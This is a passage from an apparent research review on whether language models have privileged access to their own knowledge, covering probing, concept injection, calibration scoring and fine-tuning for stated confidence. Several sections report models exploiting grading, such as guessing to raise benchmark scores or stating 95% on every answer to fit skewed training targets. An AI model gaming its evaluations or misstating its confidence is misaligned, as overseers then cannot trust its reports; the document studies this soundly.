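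Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that the usual comparison between a model and an outside predictor can hide a real advantage for the model, because models tend to get the same questions right. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. An outside model that assumed the other would succeed or fail on the same questions as itself would therefore be correct about 80% of the time, without knowing anything specific about the other model. It would be wrong on all of the remaining 20%, so private information should show up on those questions.

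They trained one probe to predict, from a model's activations at the end of a question, whether that model would answer correctly. They trained others to predict the same thing from the activations of a different model that had read the same question. Over all questions, the probes that used a different model's activations did about as well as the probe that used the model's own, for two of three models on facts and for all three on mathematics.

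When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the probe on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions. The advantage was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. It grew in the later layers, as one would expect if it came from each model retrieving facts from its own memory. The probe had no advantage in mathematics even on these questions, perhaps because the difficulty of a calculation is visible in the problem itself.

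This is the most relevant evidence for reports about knowledge, and it counts against the strongest form of the sceptical view, because a model's activations contain some information about its own factual knowledge that those of similar models lack. But a probe extracted that information, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses it when it states its confidence. The three main models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, though a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same overall pattern.

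### Planting a state and asking about it

Another approach doesn't need a rival predictor. Lindsey changed a model's activations directly and asked whether it noticed. The text of the conversation stays the same, so an outsider who reads only that text can't tell whether the activations have changed.

Concept injection begins by finding a pattern of activations for a concept. Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "poetry", then subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about, adding the pattern while the model processed the question. To succeed, the model had to respond coherently, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly.

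Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model and one of the two best performers in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The patterns also did not make the model more likely to say "yes" in general, since they had no such effect on unrelated questions to which the answer was "no".

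Failures were more common than successes. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model once denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Success also depended on explaining the experiment beforehand. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

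In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its usable responses and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection when nothing had been injected.

The wrong guesses suggest that the models did not detect *what* the researchers had injected. "Apple" was the most frequent wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to relate to it, but the guesses tended towards common, concrete and pleasant words whatever the concept was.

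In trials at four layers, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response, and right ones appeared later, after an average of about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as when it continued, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, and that the continuing injection then pushes their text towards the right word. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection in which people sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details.

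Despite the absence of false alarms, part of the apparent detection is clearly a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At many layers, Qwen with an injection was as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injection more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of introspection at the better settings.

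If a similar mechanism produces reports of uncertainty, a model might detect that something is wrong with an answer without being able to tell whether it is missing a fact, has misread the question or has confused two people. This signal would help in deciding which answers to check, but the model's explanation of why it was unsure would deserve much less trust.

### Explanations that need only the input

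Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask whether models detect changes to their activations specifically or anything unusual. They added a condition that left the activations untouched but used a prompt stating that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only possible answers were an injected thought or no interference, Llama 3.1 70B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers added text manipulation as a third answer, Llama's accuracy fell to near chance. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

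A result from Lederman and Mahowald fits this explanation less well. In one experiment, they made the conversation odd by replacing the model's opening "Ok" with an unrelated word such as "Bread". Neither of their models ever claimed to detect an injection when there was none. The two findings don't directly conflict, because a single odd word is much weaker than an instruction to be obsessed with something, and the models and prompts differed. But Lederman and Mahowald's result suggests that a general sensitivity to odd text may not account for every detection.

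Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seem to learn to read their own activations. Researchers give each sentence one of two labels, based on some measurement of the activations it produces in the model. They then show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. The model may be able to predict the labels from the sentences' wording rather than by introspection, because the wording largely determines the activations.

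Their condition for a fair test uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If *t* is the text, *h(t)* the activations it produces and *y* the label:

I(t; y) should be low, and I(h(t); y) should be high.

The earlier experiments did not meet the first requirement. In one of them, a simple classifier that saw only the initial numerical codes for the words, before the model processed them, usually matched or beat the model's own predictions. In another, the labels came from a probe trained to recognise descriptions of unethical acts. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels so that it measured something with no ordinary meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

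The same objection applies to confidence, so a correlation between a model's confidence and its correctness is not enough to show introspection. A test for introspection needs questions that look equally hard but that the model answers correctly at different rates.

### Information that does not reach the report

A model may also fail these tests because it does not report a signal that is present in its activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested this in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered parts of their computation while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the models whether anything had changed. In matching sham runs, he asked the same question without altering anything.

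Across 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs, the models' reports distinguished the two about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5007. A statistical test ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points. This result is more informative than a failure to find an effect, because it limits how large any effect could be under these conditions.

The models nevertheless contained information about whether a run had been altered. In the two models where Ferrara had adjusted the strength of the intervention, a linear probe identified altered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs, even though its training had not included those alterations. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence in that answer after a real alteration. Its stated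 confidence distinguished altered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in larger models. When a model denied detecting an injection, its middle layers had often favoured "yes" over "no" far more than they did without an injection, frequently by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Later layers then reversed the preference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied detection in Gemma 3 27B and, according to Singh and colleagues, found that adding one general-purpose vector to the activations raised reported detection by about 75% on new concepts while leaving the underlying computation largely intact. The models' tendency to deny injections therefore seems partly separate from their ability to detect them.

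Whether these findings support the "no special access" view depends on what it means. If it means that models contain no private information, the probing results from Ashuach and colleagues and from Ferrara are evidence against it. The evidence mostly supports the view if it means that models rarely put such information into words without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can produce accurate reports, but Singh and colleagues caution that it may create a new mechanism for one task instead of strengthening a general ability to introspect.

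### What philosophers require of introspection

Researchers can agree on the experimental results and still disagree about whether they count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan propose a light standard: a report must accurately describe an internal state, and that state must be causally linked to the report. A model's description of how it wrote a poem about elephants fails this standard, because the description most plausibly comes from imitating human writers.

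Their positive example concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly estimated that its temperature was low, inferring this from how consistent and predictable its recent responses had been. The report met their causal requirement because the setting had influenced the text, which had then influenced the estimate.

Song, Lederman and colleagues think a model that infers its sampling temperature from its own text is using evidence available to any reader. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence. Lindsey's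 standard for introspection would also exclude this case, because the temperature influences the model's answer through text the model has already written.

Singh and colleagues accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection, but they don't think it is sufficient, since everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review, and nobody calls that introspection. They think introspection requires a second-order process, meaning a computation about another of the system's own computations. In their view, behaviour alone can't show that a model has such a process, and researchers would have to find a separate mechanism for it inside the model.

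Some philosophical accounts of human self-knowledge also require a subject that persists over time and has the states it reports. They hold that introspection can't be mistaken about *whose* state it is, a feature the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described in 1968. Someone who feels pain may misjudge its cause, but can't sensibly wonder whether the pain is someone else's. Both requirements are hard to apply to language models, because one set of parameters can run thousands of separate conversations at once, and it is unclear which of these, if any, is the subject of the report.

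Models can also be wrong about whose state they are reporting. Qwen's claims that another model had received the injection look like such errors, although they may only reflect a tendency to say yes. In a clearer case, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said it had not, but when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it said it had.

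The case for machine introspection rests on a functional definition. Comșa and Shanahan cite Kammerer and Frankish, who in 2023 defined introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way it can use to control its behaviour. This definition allows for introspection in animals and machines, and for many kinds of access that differ from ours. Critics reply that such definitions are too broad, because ordinary self-regulation also uses information about a system's state. A functional definition is still enough for deciding whether to rely on a confidence report. An overseer needs to know whether the report changes when the model's knowledge does, and can find this out without deciding whether a persisting subject made the report.

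### When the difference matters

Reports can be accurate without privileged access. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain", and sees rain on 70% of such days, is well calibrated even though she uses only measurements and records that any colleague could use. A model could predict its own errors in the same way, so a lack of special access does not make its confidence worthless, and good calibration does not show that it introspects.

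When a well-tested model answers familiar kinds of question, it may matter little in practice where a confidence estimate comes from. The results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that an outside predictor would often do about as well as a signal from the model's own activations. An overseer could use whichever is easier to run or check.

The difference matters when a model's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it knows now. An outside predictor who relies on that behaviour will do badly on a kind of question that nobody has tested. The same problem arises when developers alter the model. If an update removed some of its medical knowledge, for example, a report that depends on the current state of that knowledge would become less confident at once, while a report based on how hard the questions seem or how the earlier version performed would not change.

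An altered model would also give the best chance of a decisive result. Researchers could take two copies of a model and train one on several thousand invented facts, such as the occupations of people who don't exist, repeating some facts so rarely that the model learns only part of the set. They would then ask the altered copy questions about these facts and have it state its confidence in words. The unaltered copy would serve as the outside predictor, using the full list of invented facts, the number of times each appeared in training, and a record of the altered copy's right and wrong answers to other questions about these facts.

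The comparison should cover only questions that look equally hard and that appeared equally often in training, so that the outsider can't tell from the wording or the training record which facts the altered copy learned. The outsider should also have no more computing power than the model uses to report on itself. Otherwise it could ask every question ten times and measure how well the answers agree. If the altered copy's stated confidence still separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the outsider's predictions did, that would be strong evidence of privileged access that affects what the model says. Researchers could then suppress a learned fact in the activations, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the stated confidence fell. If the outsider did as well as the altered copy, but a probe on the copy's activations did better than both, the private information would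 exist but the model would not be reporting it.

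## The view that reports follow what training rewards

On the third view, how accurately language models report what they know depends on what training rewards, not on a fixed ability or inability. If developers reward right answers and ignore confidence, training does not reward a model for saying "90%" about answers that are right 90% of the time. If they reward confidence that matches results, the model may learn to state such confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states the complaint behind this view: "Training optimizes what we measure", and developers rarely measure calibration.

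The view is compatible with the evidence that activations contain information about correctness. On this view, such information reaches the text only when something in training favours putting it there. Researchers can test this by changing the grading, which should change the reports even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

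They trace such errors to pretraining by comparing two tasks, writing a true statement and recognising one. Any language model can sort a mix of plausible statements, half of them true statements from the training text and half errors picked at random. A statement counts as valid only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors.

Mistakes in sorting imply mistakes in writing. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of the errors. Errors make up half the pile, so this adds 5 percentage points to its sorting error. But each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so the model will write one of them more than 10% of the time, which is twice the 5 points. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version:

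error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

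Sorting is bound to fail for facts that follow no pattern and do not appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common these facts are using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier form of this result, which did not cover prompts, or answers such as "I don't know".

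In that title, "calibrated" refers to the probabilities a model gives to whole pieces of text, not to any confidence it states. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid all errors by looking up answers in a database and otherwise writing "I don't know", though it would be a very poor model of text. Their theorem explains why a pretrained model produces wrong birthdays, but not why an assistant still writes one after post-training, when it could decline to answer.

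### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues look at how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, and guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

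Guessing can raise a model's total score substantially. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses and scores about 79, but also gives about 21 false answers. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will therefore choose the one that guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

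Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and setting the penalty for errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a chance p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 30% chance now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8, so abstaining is better. In the example with 100 questions, the guesser's score falls to 79 − 63 = 16, while the other model keeps its 70. (The September 2025 text of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 fits a threshold of two thirds.)

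The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science questions and software repair. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The researchers doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much, because a developer whose model does better on those tests will lose points on most of the other benchmarks.

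The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what a model would do if it maximised these scores. Developers also train on human ratings and examples of good answers, which may favour some caution. The paper contains no experiment in which changing the grading reduced hallucination. It also acknowledges that post-training has reduced some errors, such as repeating common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Experiments are still needed to establish how much of the guessing in current models comes from grading.

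### Why the Brier score rewards a true probability

Penalties for wrong answers teach a model when to abstain. To teach it to state a probability, developers need a score that is best when the stated number is the true one. The Brier score, the squared distance between confidence and outcome, has this property. Let p be the chance that the answer is right and q the confidence the model states. With probability p the outcome is 1 and the penalty is (1 − q)². Otherwise the outcome is 0 and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

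p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The choice of q doesn't affect the second term. The first term is smallest when q equals p, so the model minimizes its average penalty by stating the true probability. If p is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30%, 0.30 for 0% and 0.57 for 90%.

Some penalties that look just as sensible don't reward a model for stating the true probability. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 30% and only 0.30 by stating 0%. It would learn to write only 0% or 100%. Statisticians call a score "proper" if no other report has a better expected score than the true probability.

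A proper score on its own can still teach the wrong lesson, because a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. With a 50% chance of being right, an honest model has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. It could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a point for correctness:

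reward = C − (q − C)², where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If the model states its true probability, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. At 50% the expected reward is 0.25, while the absurd answer gets 0. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, would not work in place of the Brier term. At 50% the expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the absurd answer would again have the higher reward.

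Damani and colleagues use "true probability" to mean the probability that an answer is correct given the information and computation available to the predictor, since the answer is either right or wrong once the model has written it. The score therefore does not depend on where an estimate comes from. A model that can only recognise hard topics scores best by stating its average accuracy on each topic. If it can also tell which answers within a topic are more likely to be wrong, it will score higher by using that information, but the reward does not guarantee that training will teach it to do so.

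### What post-training did to calibration

Pretraining uses a proper score too. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. This view would therefore predict good calibration in a pretrained model, such as Kadavath and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. Many kinds of post-training replace that score with a reward for the preferred response, which favours putting nearly all the probability on one answer.

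OpenAI reported an early and much-cited case in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the probabilities the pretrained GPT-4 gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. Post-training made the match much worse, though it clearly improved GPT-4's results on a test of common misconceptions.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) suggests that post-training harms calibration mainly through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two responses. The paper compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: the pretrained model, the same model after it had learned to imitate example answers, and that second version after preference optimisation. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. Imitation uses the same logarithmic score as pretraining,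 whereas preference optimisation does not use a proper score. The evidence comes from a single family of models, but it fits the theory better than it fits a general claim that post-training harms calibration.

Users see a model's stated confidence, not its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in five post-trained models. Few of these models revealed token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the probability of an answer from ten samples. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 by this method and 0.024 when it stated a number. On questions about common misconceptions, the errors were 0.445 and 0.350. Asking for four possible answers, each with a probability, reduced the 0.350 to 0.198. The advantage of stated confidence was less consistent in Llama 2, and Claude 1 did worse on science questions when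 it stated its confidence.

These results show that a model's probabilities can become less reliable without its words doing so too. They don't show that one method is always better, since the later abstention study from Google DeepMind found the opposite ranking after rescaling the token probabilities.

### Training models to state their confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to express its confidence in words. They fine-tuned it on elementary arithmetic, using its observed accuracy to set the confidence it should state. They chose arithmetic partly because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so it could not succeed by copying human expressions of doubt. Its stated confidence was reasonably calibrated, even on types of question that were not in the training data.

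Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) applied a similar method to GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how well the answers agreed, and converted that agreement into the accuracy that usually went with it. They then trained the model to state that number as its confidence. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy barely changed across the three kinds of question used in training, so the training improved the reports rather than the answers.

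Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that earn a higher reward. They trained one version of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for correctness alone and another with the combined reward. The training questions came from HotpotQA and required the model to connect facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, the researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested both versions on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science. They also trained a separate classifier to predict when the first version's answers were right, leaving that version unchanged.

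| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

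When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its calibration error on both sets equaled the share of wrong answers. This pattern, also seen in GPT-4o's answers about tables, is a sign that the model almost always reported 100% confidence. Training had removed the little information that the pretrained model's confidence contained. The combined reward prevented this but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point.

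This is the most direct support for the view, because the two versions differed mainly in their reward and gave very different reports. The version with the combined reward also analyzed its uncertainty in writing before stating a number, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 without the analysis, and giving the other version the same instructions lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The version with the combined reward still had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks, and it sometimes stated high confidence in several answers that could not all be right.

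Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to report whether they know the answer to a trivia question. The model answers the question in one conversation and, in another, says "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows the answer. It scores 2 points if it said "yes" and answered correctly, 0 if it said "yes" and answered wrongly, and 1 if it said "no", whether or not its answer was right. A model that always said "no" would therefore gain nothing by giving wrong answers on purpose. Because the reward depends on two separate conversations, the researchers replaced ordinary gradient training with a method that makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores each, and shifts the model's parameters towards the copies that did best.

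They measure the result with d′, a statistic from psychology:

d′ = z(share of "yes" when the answer is right) − z(share of "yes" when it is wrong)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that answers "yes" at the same rate in both cases scores 0, whatever that rate is, and the researchers call a score of about 1 moderate. Training raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0.29 to 1.02. Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. The 3-billion-parameter model therefore reached the level of much stronger systems on this one measure.

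Training of this kind can also fail. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registered his plan for Gemma 3 4B before running the evaluation. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Under this plan, he kept only questions whose most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false answers. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points.

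The filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model could do well in training by writing "95%" every time. When Cacioli restored the removed questions, AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. He had not planned this second experiment in advance and calls it exploratory. The model learned only two levels of confidence. Answers it marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those it marked 5% were right 22.3%. Both experiments support the view, since the model learned what its training targets rewarded rather than what Cacioli had hoped to teach.

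### Whether training ties reports to the model's own state

The main objection is that none of this requires self-knowledge. A model might learn a better style of hedging, spreading its confidence ratings over a wider range because the training examples do. Or it might learn which topics are hard, which an outsider could also learn. Either would improve some scores without making the reports depend on what the model itself knows.

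The hedging explanation is the easier one to test. Cacioli trained a second copy of Gemma on the same answers and the same confidence levels, but assigned the levels to questions at random. If the format alone produced the gain, this copy should have improved too, but its AUROC was 0.501, about chance. Style can still account for some apparent successes. In Cacioli's earlier paper, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning changed how a model distributed its confidence, but he detected no gain in how well that confidence tracked correctness. The intervals around his estimates were wide, so he may have missed a real effect.

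Ruling out topic difficulty is harder. Lin and colleagues checked whether simple features of the arithmetic questions, such as the size of the numbers, could explain GPT-3's performance, and found that they could not. Damani and colleagues made a stronger comparison with a separate classifier, which began as a copy of the same pretrained model and could learn complicated signs of difficulty. On unfamiliar tasks, the classifier's AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the self-reporting model. This suggests that a model gains something by judging its own answers, but the classifier and the self-reporting model were judging answers from different models. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the classifier did better than the self-reporting model on mathematics (0.78 compared with 0.67) and slightly worse elsewhere. The HotpotQA training also had a visible cue, since anyone who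 reads the paragraphs can notice that one is missing.

Improvement in new domains is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because learning which questions are generally hard would also help there. The gains are also smaller than in the training domains. Steyvers and colleagues found that training on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia helped with medical and legal questions, but less than with questions from the domains used in training. Cacioli's model reached an AUROC of only 0.616 on MMLU, up from 0.535.

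Changing how the model is asked is a better test. If training connected the reports to an internal estimate, the model should be able to use that estimate in another format. Steyvers and colleagues trained models either to state a confidence or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on one task did not reliably improve the other, and broad gains required training on both together. Park and colleagues had more success with a prompt, not seen in training, that let the model write "I don't know" instead of answering. For Qwen2.5-3B, the match between abstaining and being unable to answer rose from 60% to 78%. That measure does not correct for a general increase in caution, so it is less convincing than d′.

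Testing a model on facts it has only just learned should separate self-knowledge from topic difficulty more cleanly. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of a set of questions about fictional events, and the model then answered about half of the whole set correctly. Next, they used only ordinary trivia to train it to report its knowledge. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that the reports depend on the model's internal state.

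Their other figures make this result much less secure. After the training, the model answered 48.91% of the fictional questions incorrectly, and its "yes" or "no" matched the correctness of its answer 48.97% of the time. A model that said "no" to every question would have matched 48.91% of the time. Unless the table contains an error, a d′ of 0.65 is possible with these numbers only if the model said "yes" to well under 1% of the questions. The apparent self-knowledge would then rest on a few "yes" answers, and the model would have denied knowing nearly everything it had just learned.

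Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models' confidence tracks after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned ten open models, each with an added probe, to predict the probability that the model would give to the right option on a multiple-choice question. Before fine-tuning, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with this probability. Afterwards, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with it on topics left out of the training.

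They then compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, consistency, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the model's probabilities ÷ log of the number of options)

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one, right or wrong. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on new arithmetic topics, which resembled the ones used in training. On new medical topics, its confidence followed consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). Most of the models showed the same pattern on medical and general science questions. The link to consistency appeared early in training and carried over between datasets, while the link to accuracy appeared later and held mainly on questions similar to the training material.

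This finding counts against the idea that training teaches only style or a list of hard topics, because the trained confidence closely followed the consistency of the model's own answers, although other models may waver on many of the same questions. But consistency is a poor guide when a model is reliably wrong. On medical questions where Qwen3.5-9B almost always chose the same wrong option, its trained confidence was far too high. Similarly, a model that answers "architect" every time someone asks about Henry Feilden could be trained this way and still report that it knows.

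## Whether stated confidence reflects an internal signal

When a model writes "90%" after an answer, the number may come from an internal estimate of whether the answer is right, from cues that an outsider could use just as well, or from habits that training rewarded. Researchers have tried to decide between these three explanations by examining a model's activations while it computes its confidence.

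### What probes, steering and patching can prove

At each token, a model passes a long list of numbers through a series of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers can read this list, change it, or copy it from one run to another.

If a probe can predict a model's confidence from the activations at some token, information about confidence is present there, but the model may not use it. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes that could predict Gemma 3 27B's confidence from the second token after the answer, yet interfering with the activations at that token had no effect on the confidence score Gemma gave.

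Steering changes the activations by adding a direction to them, as in the abstention study with Gemma. For stated confidence, the calculation is

new activations = old activations + strength × (high-confidence average − low-confidence average)

If pushing a model's internal state along a direction raises its stated confidence, something along that direction influences the stated confidence. But the two groups of cases used to find the direction may differ in other ways too, and a strong push can put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce.

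Patching copies activations from one run into another, at a chosen token and layer. If the model then states the confidence it gave in the first run, the copied activations carry enough information to change the report. Patching doesn't identify that information, because the copy includes everything the model has computed there, such as the topic and the content of the answer. Researchers can also replace the activations with an average to test whether the report depends on the information there.

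### From the answer to the number

Kumaran and colleagues used all of these methods to find out when Gemma computes its confidence. It might do so only when it has to write the number, using the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result, and retrieve it later.

In the main experiments, Gemma answered trivia questions and chose a confidence level from a list, without writing out any reasoning. Its choices were moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12. The researchers focused on two tokens, the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the confidence level.

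Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25, and steering at the colon changed it most in layers 30 to 35, so the signal seems to appear at the line break first. Steering at the token from which Gemma produces the first word of its answer had no effect, which suggests that the stated confidence does not simply repeat the signal that selected the answer.

In the patching test, the researchers replaced the activations of the answer's tokens in high-confidence cases with averages from other questions. Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring them at the colon brought back nearly all of it, but only in later layers.

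The activations at the line break might still represent the content of the answer rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers copied these activations between unrelated questions. Copying from a low-confidence case to a high-confidence one lowered Gemma's confidence on the receiving question, and copying in the other direction raised it. These shifts were larger than those caused by copying between two cases with the same confidence.

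Finally, the researchers cut individual links in Gemma's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. They did this with a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Link cut | Share of digits that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the answer to the line break | about 20% | 22–28 |
| From the line break to the colon | about 21% | 30–36 |
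| From the question and answer directly to the colon | about 10%, as for an irrelevant link | none |

These results support the second account, in which information goes from the answer to the line break and from there to the number. They don't show that this is the only route, since most digits stayed the same whichever link the researchers cut. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the link from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. The researchers call the route dominant but not exclusive. They found a similar role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers.

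The stored signal also contains more information than token probabilities do. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues call this "sophisticated self-evaluation". But stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

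The experiments are good evidence that Gemma's confidence reports meet Lindsey's condition of grounding, because changing the internal state changes the report. They are not evidence of privileged access. The researchers pasted Gemma's earlier answer into a new prompt, which produces the same activations at the line break as if Gemma had just written it. Gemma's evaluation therefore draws on its knowledge of the subject and on text that an outsider could also read.

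### Components that raise the number

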